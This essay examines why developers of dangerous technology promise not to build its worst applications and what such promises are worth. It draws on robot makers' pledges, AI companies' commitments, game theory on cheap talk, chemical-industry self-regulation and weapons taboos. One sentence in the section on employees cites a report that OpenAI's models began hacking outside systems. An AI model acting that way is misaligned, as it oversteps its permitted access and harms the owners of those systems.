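# The "torment nexus" problem: why developers of dangerous technology promise not to build the worst version, and what the promise is worth

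## Where the phrase comes from and what kinds of promise it covers

"Torment nexus" is a joke name for a technology that fiction warned against and that a company then builds. The torment nexus problem, named after the joke, is the narrower case of developers who build a powerful technology while promising not to build or sell its most alarming application. Robot makers have promised not to arm their robots. AI companies have said they would hold back a model they could not make safe, and they forbid customers to use their models for weapons. Some observers think such promises restrain the people who make them. Others regard them as publicity, and still others object that companies should not be the ones choosing the limits.

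### The tweet and the road map

The phrase comes from a joke that Alex Blechman, an American writer and game designer, posted on Twitter on 8 November 2021. In it, a science fiction author says, "In my book I invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale", and a tech company announces, "At long last, we have created the Torment Nexus", crediting the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. About two weeks earlier, Facebook had announced its new name, Meta, and presented its plans for a "metaverse", a shared virtual world named after the one in Neal Stephenson's satirical novel *Snow Crash*. Know Your Meme's *Torment Nexus* reproduces the tweet with its timestamp and reports more than 35,000 retweets and 120,800 likes in seven months. Some accounts date the tweet to 2022, perhaps because it kept circulating that year. People posted it when MoviePass, a cinema subscription service,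 planned to track viewers' eyes during advertisements, and again when Netflix announced a real game show modelled on its drama *Squid Game*.

The phrase now has an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which defines it as a fictional dystopian invention that "inspires or resembles" an unwanted later creation. The definition therefore applies even when the fiction did not inspire the later creation. Most people who use the joke point to a resemblance, which is no evidence that anyone at the company read the book.

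Charles Stross, a British science fiction novelist, made the stronger claim that science fiction does inspire the people who build the technology. He gave a talk on the theme in Stuttgart in November 2023 and published the argument in Scientific American that December as *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...*. He argues that the richest people in technology grew up on science fiction that is now 30 to 50 years old, and that they have more than half a trillion dollars between them to spend on realising it. Its writers, he says, were entertainers who recycled one another's material to please an audience, so "any foresight is strictly coincidental". The fiction also carried the politics of the editors who shaped the genre, Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell, and Stross counts elitism, "scientific" racism and a blithe faith in technical fixes among its assumptions.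 Founders who use these books as a guide to what to build therefore absorb their politics too.

In the Stuttgart talk, Stross applied the same argument to people who worry about AI. Governments had just met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the technology's dangers. *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) reproduces the passage in which he described the meeting's "panicky agenda" as a product of science fiction stories. If he is right, the catastrophe that a company promises to avoid may also come from a novel, and may be a poor guide to the harm the company is most likely to do.

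Noah Smith, an economics blogger, replied to Stross in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*. He found hardly any torment nexuses among Stross's examples, because novelists mostly treat Mars colonies, orbital habitats and longer lives as good things. He also pointed out that the joke is about people who miss an author's warning, whereas the billionaires in Stross's essay understand Gernsback and Campbell and agree with them. Both points are fair, and they leave Stross with a complaint about bad values rather than ignored warnings.

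The reading habits of AI executives also fit the joke badly. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, report an emerging consensus that tech billionaires have misread dystopias as utopias, but observe that the author these men name most often is Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels portray a society of abundance under mostly benevolent machine minds. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the series the best picture of a future after human-level AI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cites it in an essay on what AI could achieve. Boucher and McAvan think the novels give such people a ready-made vocabulary for justifying what they build but do not determine what they build.

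The science fiction writer Vajra Chandrasekera objects to the joke for a different reason, which is that it excuses authors. Chandrasekera said that writers who claim they were only issuing a warning "kind of did, a little bit, mean to make it sound cool" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Torment Nexus*). Stross comes close to conceding this when he writes that authors like the torment nexus because it makes "a cool setting for a noir detective story" (quoted in Willison 2023).

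### A developer who has read the warning

The company in Blechman's tweet doesn't realize it has done anything wrong. Real AI developers, by contrast, know the warning and often repeat it. As Smith pointed out, they say they want "friendly" or "aligned" AI, meaning systems that do what people intend, and want to avoid the kind in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or the *Terminator* films. Martin Paul Eve, a British scholar of literature, criticized this position in a 2024 book, writing that Silicon Valley's corporations "pursue the apocalyptic endgame that they say they wish to avoid".

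A developer in this position separates the general technology, which it builds and sells, from the worst version, the application it considers unacceptable. For a maker of walking robots, the worst version might be a robot with a gun on its back. For an AI company, it might be a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that picks human targets without a human decision. The joke doesn't make this distinction, because no part of its torment nexus is acceptable. Real promises are hard to judge mostly because their value depends on where the developer draws the line and how much of the worst version already exists once the general technology is built.

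### Leonardo and Gatling

Inventors were drawing such lines long before there were technology companies. The Codex Leicester is a notebook that Leonardo da Vinci compiled largely in Florence between 1504 and 1508, according to Museo Galileo's *Water as Microscope of Nature*. In it he mentions a method of staying under water for a long time but declines to describe it. His reason, given in *The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci*, was "the evil nature of men", who would use the method to sink ships with the people in them. He was willing to share other devices, which he called "not dangerous" because the mouth of the breathing tube stays above the surface, held up by air sacks or cork, where it presumably gives the diver away. If this was a promise, he made it in his own notebook, and nobody could hold him to it.

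Richard Gatling, the American who invented the hand-cranked rapid-fire gun, argued instead that it would save lives by reducing the size of armies. In a letter to a friend, which HistoryNet dates to 1877, he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and seeing the wounded, sick and dead return. He noted that most of the dead had died of sickness, not in battle. If one man with a fast enough gun could do the work of a hundred, he reasoned, the gun would "supersede the necessity of large armies", and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease. American Heritage groups him with the many inventors who hoped to discourage war by making it more terrible, but in this passage he argues for needing fewer soldiers, not for deterring war.

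Unlike Leonardo, Gatling did not withhold his invention. He made a forecast, which depended on generals responding to a hundredfold gain in firepower by sending fewer soldiers. They could just as well send the same number with better guns, and the armies of 1914 were far larger than those Gatling had watched leave Indianapolis. Developers still make such forecasts alongside their promises, and the two are easy to confuse, but a developer who predicts that a technology will do good has not agreed to refrain from anything.

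### Three forms of promise

An *abstention promise* is a public statement that a developer will not build or sell a named application at all. Six robot makers made one in October 2022, when Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics signed an open letter (Axios, *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, they pledge that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" and that they will not weaponize the software that runs such robots or support others in doing so. They address the robotics industry and the public, neither of which gave anything in return. The pledge covers only one class of robot, and the signatories say they take no issue with existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.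 They do not say who may amend or withdraw the pledge, so in practice each company decides for itself. Google's 2018 list of AI applications that it would not pursue was also an abstention promise.

Whoever can change a promise usually also decides what it means. In 2026 Boston Dynamics dropped a sale of its four-legged robot Spot to a firm that supplies police departments, after employees objected to a plan to attach "flash bang" grenades, which stun people with light and noise, to the robots. The company explained that the deal risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge", according to Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*. The letter doesn't settle whether a stun grenade is a weapon, or whether a police supplier falls under the exception for governments. The company had to decide both, and under pressure from its staff it decided against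 the sale.

A *conditional promise* lets a developer build the technology but commits it to stop, or not to release, if the technology reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below such thresholds. Companies make these promises to governments and to the public, about a level of danger that may never arrive. The company usually writes the thresholds and may revise them, and it usually judges both whether a model has reached them and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can therefore depart from its promise without openly breaking it, by moving the threshold or judging its own safeguards generously.

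A *use restriction* is a term in a contract or policy that forbids a buyer certain uses of a product it already has. OpenAI's usage policies of January 2024 included the instruction "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others", and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The seller writes the restriction, but the customer makes the promise, to the seller. The public is not a party, so if the seller ignores a breach, there may be little anyone else can do. A seller can usually rewrite a standard policy for all its customers by itself, but changing a negotiated contract requires both sides to agree. A large enough buyer can press to have the term removed, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in 2026.

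Public statements often mix these forms. The robot makers, for instance, also said they would review their customers' intended applications "when possible", so part of their promise concerns how buyers use the robots rather than what the companies make.

### Why the worst version is hard to wall off

All three forms run into the problem of *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A robot that can climb stairs to inspect a boiler can also carry a weapon up them. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that the 2022 pledge responded to "makeshift efforts by individuals attempting to weaponize commercially available robots". A maker can keep an abstention promise to the letter while buyers arm its robots, because the maker has already solved the hard part, which is getting the robot to walk. Leonardo could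 separate his safe device from his dangerous one by the position of a tube, but software and general-purpose machines can seldom be divided so clearly into safe and dangerous versions.

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for a statement that a speaker can make or abandon without penalty. Such a statement is weak evidence of future conduct, because companies that mean to keep their word and companies that don't both find it convenient to make it. The opposite is a promise backed by a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking or withdrawing the promise, or makes doing so impossible. A person who wants to stop smoking might hand a friend a large sum to give away at the first cigarette. A company might sign a contract with a penalty clause, or give an outside body a veto over its decisions. The robot makers' letter contains no such arrangement, although its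 signatories asked policymakers to prohibit the misuse of such robots, and a law would bind them along with everyone else.

Even a penalty has no effect if nobody learns of the breach. *Verification* is any procedure that lets outsiders check whether a promise is being kept. The case of Unitree, the one Chinese signatory of the robot letter, shows how hard this can be. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots in joint exercises between China and Cambodia, alongside armed drones and soldiers. A Chinese soldier told the broadcaster that the robot could replace humans in reconnaissance and "target strikes". The footage does not establish that Unitree armed the robots, supported anyone who did, or even knew about the exercise. Unitree may not be free to explain its involvement. The research firm Kharon quotes Austin Wang as saying that under newer Chinese rules on military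 information, the company could not disclose what it knows "without breaking the law".

### Where the views part

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what the promises are worth, and much of the disagreement is about facts. They disagree about whether a developer will keep its promise when that means losing a large contract or falling behind a competitor, and whether a seller can still control what a buyer does with the product after the sale. Another problem is *substitution*, in which a rival supplies what one developer has refused to supply. A refusal may change little besides who gets paid if a rival steps in within months, but the delay may matter a good deal if the rival needs years.

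Other questions are about how a promise is monitored and enforced. Outsiders may or may not be able to tell when a company breaks it. Review boards and independent evaluators may change what the company builds, or only what it publishes. Some legal and financial arrangements might make a nonbinding promise hard to abandon, but it is unclear which of them would still bind a company that wanted to get out.

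People also disagree about what developers should promise not to build, and evidence about kept and broken promises cannot settle that. A developer might keep its word for decades and still have drawn the line in the wrong place, if it ruled out the catastrophe in the novel but kept selling something that did damage of a more ordinary kind. People who worry about this want to know why the developer got to decide where the line went.

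## The case that such promises are worth little

Sceptics can think these promises are nearly worthless even when the developers are sincere, because most are easy to make and don't bind the company. They add that a company can profit from making one. The products it does build may look mild by comparison, buyers may conclude that the technology is powerful, and voters may decide that they don't need a law.

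### A promise that any company would make

Suppose ten companies could each build some dangerous product. Three are sincere and would refuse to build it even at a large loss, while the other seven would build it as soon as it became profitable. Outsiders can't tell which are which, but customers, recruits and regulators treat a company better if they believe it is sincere. If only the three sincere companies promised not to build the product, outsiders would trust any company that promised, and the other seven could gain that trust by promising too, without giving anything up. So all ten promise, because a company that stayed silent would look suspicious. An outsider who picks a company at random then has a 30% chance of picking a sincere one, the same as before the promises.

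Game theorists call this outcome "babbling". The general theory comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will divide the range of possibilities into intervals and report only which interval the truth falls in.

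Suppose a company knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the public takes precautions to match the danger it infers. The company wants precautions too, but always 0.1 lower than the danger warrants. Nobody would believe an exact figure from the company, because it has a reason to understate the danger. The most it can credibly report is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it reports "below", the public prepares for the middle of that range, 0.35, and if it reports "above", the public prepares for 0.85. A company whose true figure is 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so companies on either side of 0.7 have no reason to misreport. If the company wanted precautions lower by 0.25 or more, no such threshold would exist and the public would learn nothing from its report.

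According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, but talk conveys no information when one side's gain is the other's loss. The sceptics' conclusion therefore depends on the claim that an insincere company wants to be believed as much as a sincere one does. That is plausible for a company selling to a worried public, but less obvious for an AI company whose managers would be among the victims of the catastrophe they describe.

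The record of AI companies looks much like the ten-company example. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on securing their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. All 16 had made the same promises, so nobody could have used them to predict which companies would do well. Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy, since a company that guarded its weights closely but published nothing about it would also score zero.

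### Looking moderate and looking powerful

A company that disowns an extreme product also changes what people compare its other products with. A robot that patrols a housing estate with a camera looks restrained next to a robot with a rifle, and software that ranks targets for an officer to approve looks like the responsible choice next to a weapon that picks its own targets. If the company had said nothing, people might have compared the patrol robot with having no robot at all. In their 2022 letter, the robot makers encouraged the comparison with extreme products, intentionally or not, by making an exception for existing defence and police technology.

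The comparison may reassure employees as well. In *How to not build the Torment Nexus* (2025), the designer Mike Monteiro says he thinks most people who stay in such jobs have persuaded themselves that what they are building "isn't that bad". He doesn't say that promises not to build something worse help persuade them, and the contrast argument rests more on intuition than on measurement. Researchers could easily test it by showing two groups the same patrol robot, telling only one group that the maker refuses to arm it, and asking both whether the police should buy it. Even if the group told of the refusal were keener, it might have a good reason, since a robot that nobody will arm is safer than one that somebody might.

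Investors and buyers may take such a promise as a sign of what the company can build. A company that says it won't release a model because the model could break into banks has also announced that it can make one. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype. VICE's June 2023 podcast episode *Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all* applied the idea to AI, calling predictions of ruin "what people tell you when they're selling something". Vinsel's own complaint is at least partly about academics. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a later piece in which he faults critical researchers for chasing hyped new technologies that few people use yet and neglecting those that do harm now.

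In a 2026 New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, they should stop work immediately and lobby to make their rivals stop too. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people for gain, perhaps to make the technology look powerful before they sell shares to the public, or to attract engineers who share the fear. He asks readers to imagine Ford reporting that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that the technology was too important to slow down.

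Newport's best example is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release the model publicly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software bugs. The company shared it with a few organizations so they could patch their systems, and later released a version with guardrails for general use. Newport observes that the episode strengthened Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that it is unclear why the company could not have added the guardrails in April.

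The dilemma leaves out a company that believes in the danger but expects less careful rivals to carry on anyway. Newport answers that a rival's bad conduct doesn't give anyone the right to do the same. That may be sound ethics, but it isn't evidence that such a company is insincere. His essay also shows that this kind of advertising can hurt a company. After the later release, the Trump administration put the models on an export-control list, which forced Anthropic to disable access for a time. Newport thinks plaintiffs may one day quote the companies' warnings against them in court. Anthropic also gave up whatever it would have earned by selling Mythos widely in April. These harms don't prove that the warning was sincere, but a company can profit from a warning it believes.

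When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in the summer of 2026, critics saw other motives. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* that the journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols suspected the big American companies of hoping to keep smaller domestic rivals from catching up and to save money on research. It is easy to come up with more suspicions like these, but a sceptic who treats every warning as an advertisement and every silence as concealment is making a claim that no evidence could test. It is also hard to convince one person that a product is both mild and frightening, so anyone who uses the contrast and advertisement arguments together should say which audience is supposed to believe which claim.

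### Keeping the law away

Voluntary promises may do most harm if people accept them in place of a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assume that political campaigning takes time and money. If companies restrain themselves enough, citizens may decide that a law would add too little to be worth campaigning for. In this model, companies restrain themselves because of the threat of a law. They also found that American firms cut their toxic releases when that threat, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew. A later model, in Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, suggests that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

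Experiments can test whether promises weaken the demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran theirs on voters, environmental activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary industry plan and asked again. The plans called for containers made of either 30% or 70% recycled material, with either half or all of the companies taking part.

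Modest plans made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, especially when every company joined. Malhotra (2019) reports that in his team's simulations, the side that wanted regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry adopted the shallow plan, and 4% when it adopted the deep one. He concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". If the same holds for AI, a weak promise from every leading company would do more to hold off a law than a strong promise from one.

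Other experiments point the opposite way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) found that announced changes in corporate practice, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, can increase public support for legislation, though the effect depends on people's politics. The two results may be compatible, because the 2019 study asked about laws requiring what the companies had already started to do, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went further. A promise might therefore make it easier to pass a law requiring what was promised, but harder to pass a stricter one.

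When companies made their White House commitments in 2023, DeepLearning.AI, itself part of the AI industry, suggested in *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines* that such guidelines, if companies observed them in good faith, "could ease the pressure to assert top-down control". Most Americans said they supported the commitments, according to Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, although many did not trust the companies to develop AI responsibly. If the pledges did ease the pressure, plenty of it remained in 2026, when voters in a poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The poll can't show whether the pledges had an effect, because nobody knows how high support for required review would have been without them.

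### What the chemical companies did

A promise that replaces a law would do little damage if companies kept it as faithfully as they would have obeyed the law. Economists have studied such promises most closely in the American chemical industry. Its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association wanted to improve the public's view of the industry and expected stricter regulation, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

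Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not limit emissions. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

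King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members across 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members. King and Lenox took each plant's releases of 246 chemicals from a federal register and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

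Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, and they advised caution about claiming that the programme had made its members worse. A before-and-after comparison was less favourable to the programme. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate hardly changed, and this difference remained after allowing for fixed differences between companies.

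King and Lenox suspected that membership was a "smoke screen" that hid the bad companies by making companies look alike. They also considered a kinder explanation, that members had reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

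The programme has a much better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. They therefore used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which they expected to affect whether a company joined but not its accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents for every 100 plants, which they still thought worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

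Yet Vidovic and colleagues list other work by the same two economists among the studies in which voluntary programmes led to worse pollution. Perhaps the results differ because an explosion is hard to hide and damages the company's own plant, whereas extra fumes mostly harm the neighbours.

From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents either. But the auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, not that it had reached a particular level of emissions. Auditing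 the emissions themselves might have had more effect.

Responsible Care seems to have failed to prevent government regulation, though it may have delayed it. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. King came to think that the threat of regulation can make voluntary programmes work. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that effective programmes use that threat, or pressure from nongovernmental organizations, to discipline their members. An industry that reduces the demand for regulation may therefore lose one of its reasons to keep its promises.

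Responsible Care is an imperfect analogy for a promise not to build something. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy its pollution code, which asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", by using less paper in its offices. A promise not to put weapons on robots leaves less room for such nominal compliance, but the dispute over stun grenades showed that it leaves some.

### When a free promise becomes costly

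The sceptics' case would be weaker if companies that made a promise generally behaved better than similar companies that did not, and there is some evidence in the accident figures that this can happen. It would also be weaker if many companies declined to promise, because they would have no reason to refuse a promise that demanded nothing of them. A company that lobbied for penalties on breaking its own promise would be hard to accuse of using the promise to avoid regulation. The robot makers did ask policymakers to prohibit misuse of their products, but that request commits them to little until there is a bill to support. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be companies that kept their promises when breaking them was profitable, but Google's decision in 2025 to drop its promise on weapons supports the sceptics.

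Defenders of the promises reply that a promise that was easy to make can become hard to break. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum. At one end, speakers can lie without penalty, and at the other, they can keep quiet but cannot lie. A company may move toward the second end without meaning to, as engineers take jobs because of the promise and customers design products around it.

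Suppose breaking a promise would now cost a company $30 million in lost staff and customers. The company will turn down a $20 million contract that would break the promise, whether or not it originally meant to keep it. The promise then restrains the company even though nobody has learned whether it was sincere. Boston Dynamics' cancelled sale to a police supplier may be an example.

Companies that foresee the cost will also think harder before they promise. In the ten-company example, suppose the trust a promise earns is worth $10 million. A company that expects a forbidden contract worth $50 million does better by staying silent and earning the $50 million than by promising, breaking its word and ending up with $30 million. If four of the seven insincere companies are in that position, only six companies promise, and the chance that a company that promises is sincere rises from 30% to 50%.

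A sceptic can accept the arithmetic but doubt the figures. Even after promising, the company would gain more from the $50 million contract than it would lose from the $30 million penalty, and the most alarming applications may attract the largest contracts. The size of the penalty also depends on how many employees and customers would actually leave.

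## The case that such promises restrain developers

Defenders of these promises can admit that some companies make them for show, because their argument is about what other people do with a promise once it is public. Employees can quote it to their managers, and rivals can match it. Over decades it may become a taboo or a law, at which point the company no longer decides whether to keep it.

### Employees and rivals

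If a company has made a public promise, a manager defending a disputed project has to argue that it fits the company's own words or admit that the company has changed its mind. Without a promise, an engineer who objects can appeal only to conscience, and the manager can reply that other people's consciences differ. A promise also helps employees act together, because colleagues can see the same breach. Someone who wouldn't resign alone over a vague unease might sign a letter about a specific violation. The employees who opposed the stun-grenade plan at Boston Dynamics could point to a published pledge, and the company cited it when it dropped the sale. Google's employees protested in 2018 without such a promise and got one afterwards.

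Employees can also complain without success. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A promise about a named product probably helps employees more than a promise to be careful, because managers can dispute for months how much testing is enough but would find it harder to dispute whether a robot has a gun on it.

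Rivals can use promises to coordinate. Suppose two companies would both prefer that neither built some weapon, but each fears being the only one without it. Each company scores the outcome as 4 if both hold back, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 0 if only its rival builds. A company that sees a 50% chance of its rival holding back has an expected score of 2 if it holds back and 2.5 if it builds, so it builds. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2. If a company puts the chance above two-thirds, it does better by holding back. A pair of promises could raise both companies' estimates above that level without changing any of the scores.

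In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a weakness in this kind of argument. A company that secretly plans to build would make the same promise, because it scores 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back. Gary Charness tested this objection in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that players who announced the cooperative move before choosing mostly went on to make it. His players had little money at stake, but people seem to be more honest in such games than the theory predicts.

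The argument fails if building alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each company then does better by building, even if it is certain that its rival won't. The argument therefore works only if a company would build the worst version mainly out of fear that someone else will.

### How two kinds of weapon became taboo

Many people attribute the absence of nuclear war since 1945 to fear of retaliation. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, thinks this explanation is incomplete, because the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she studied American decisions in several wars, including those in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf.

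She describes how protest movements and governments without nuclear weapons attached a stigma to using them. At first American officials treated the stigma as an obstacle. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained in 1953 that the government had to find some way of removing the taboo. Later officials counted the outrage that a nuclear strike would cause as a reason not to launch one. By the Gulf War of 1991, many had come to share the taboo and barely considered using the weapons. A promise might work the same way on a company, whose managers may keep it at first to avoid a scandal and later because they think of themselves as people who don't build such things.

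The taboo may be weaker than Tannenwald suggests. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons were just as likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to. Presidents may feel the taboo more strongly than voters do. But it covers only the use of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads while it was growing. It is therefore better evidence for restrictions on use than for promises not to build.

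Chemical weapons are closer to the torment nexus problem, because governments renounced them before they had any. At The Hague in 1899, delegates agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that this early agreement mattered even though it didn't prevent gas warfare in the First World War. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder wasn't a projectile. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war.

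Yet the idea that gas needed a special excuse survived. Governments banned the use of gas again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and in the Second World War armies in Europe kept large stocks of it but did not use them on the battlefield. Price doubts that the cruelty of gas alone explains this restraint, since soldiers accepted shells and flamethrowers that also killed horribly. He thinks people had learned to regard gas as a separate category of weapon. Fear of retaliation surely helped too, since Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan in China, against opponents who could not respond with gas of their own.

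Price's history suggests that a norm can survive a serious breach if people go on calling it a breach. Bashar al-Assad's government used gas in Syria's civil war but always denied it, which it would have had no reason to do if gas were an ordinary weapon. But such norms strengthen very slowly. Governments did not agree to ban the production and stockpiling of chemical weapons and allow inspections until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, 94 years after the promise at The Hague.

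### Recombinant DNA, blinding lasers and mirror bacteria

Restraint has sometimes come much sooner. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the leading technique for such work.

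As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause for about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded containment. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded in June 1976, then relaxed them as the dangers began to look smaller than feared. The scientists had paused the research until they could agree on how to continue it, much as a company would under a conditional promise.

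Governments gave up blinding lasers for good. By the early 1990s several countries were working on lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight from a distance, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s. In October 1995 governments agreed on a protocol that bans using lasers designed to blind people permanently or transferring them to anyone. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser at about the same time. The protocol took effect in 1998, before any army had adopted such weapons on a large scale.

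The armies did not give up much. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if someone is blinded by accident, and the protocol does not forbid making or storing blinding lasers. The ban also came from governments under pressure from campaigners, not from companies that had promised to abstain. It supports the defenders' claim that a limit set early can become law, but gives little evidence about whether a developer would set one.

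Some scientists who had worked towards creating mirror bacteria have since warned of their dangers. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognize their targets by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect such a cell. A group of 38 scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Science, December 2024) that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural checks. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the signatories who had worked towards mirror cells, gave up the work.

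The signatories asked scientists not to pursue mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the subject, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, although it has no power to impose one. Much of the argument since then has been about how early to stop. Mirror proteins could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would help chemists make them, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Scientists have not yet had to resist much temptation, since the signatories thought a mirror cell would take at least a decade to build.

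### Whether AI has the same advantages

In each of these cases, few people could do the work, they stood to earn little from the forbidden part, and they could say fairly clearly what was forbidden. The biologists also depended on one another for grants and publication, so a scientist who ignored the others could lose a career. Berg came to think this dependence was essential. In 2008 he wrote that scientists at public institutions should settle such questions early, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

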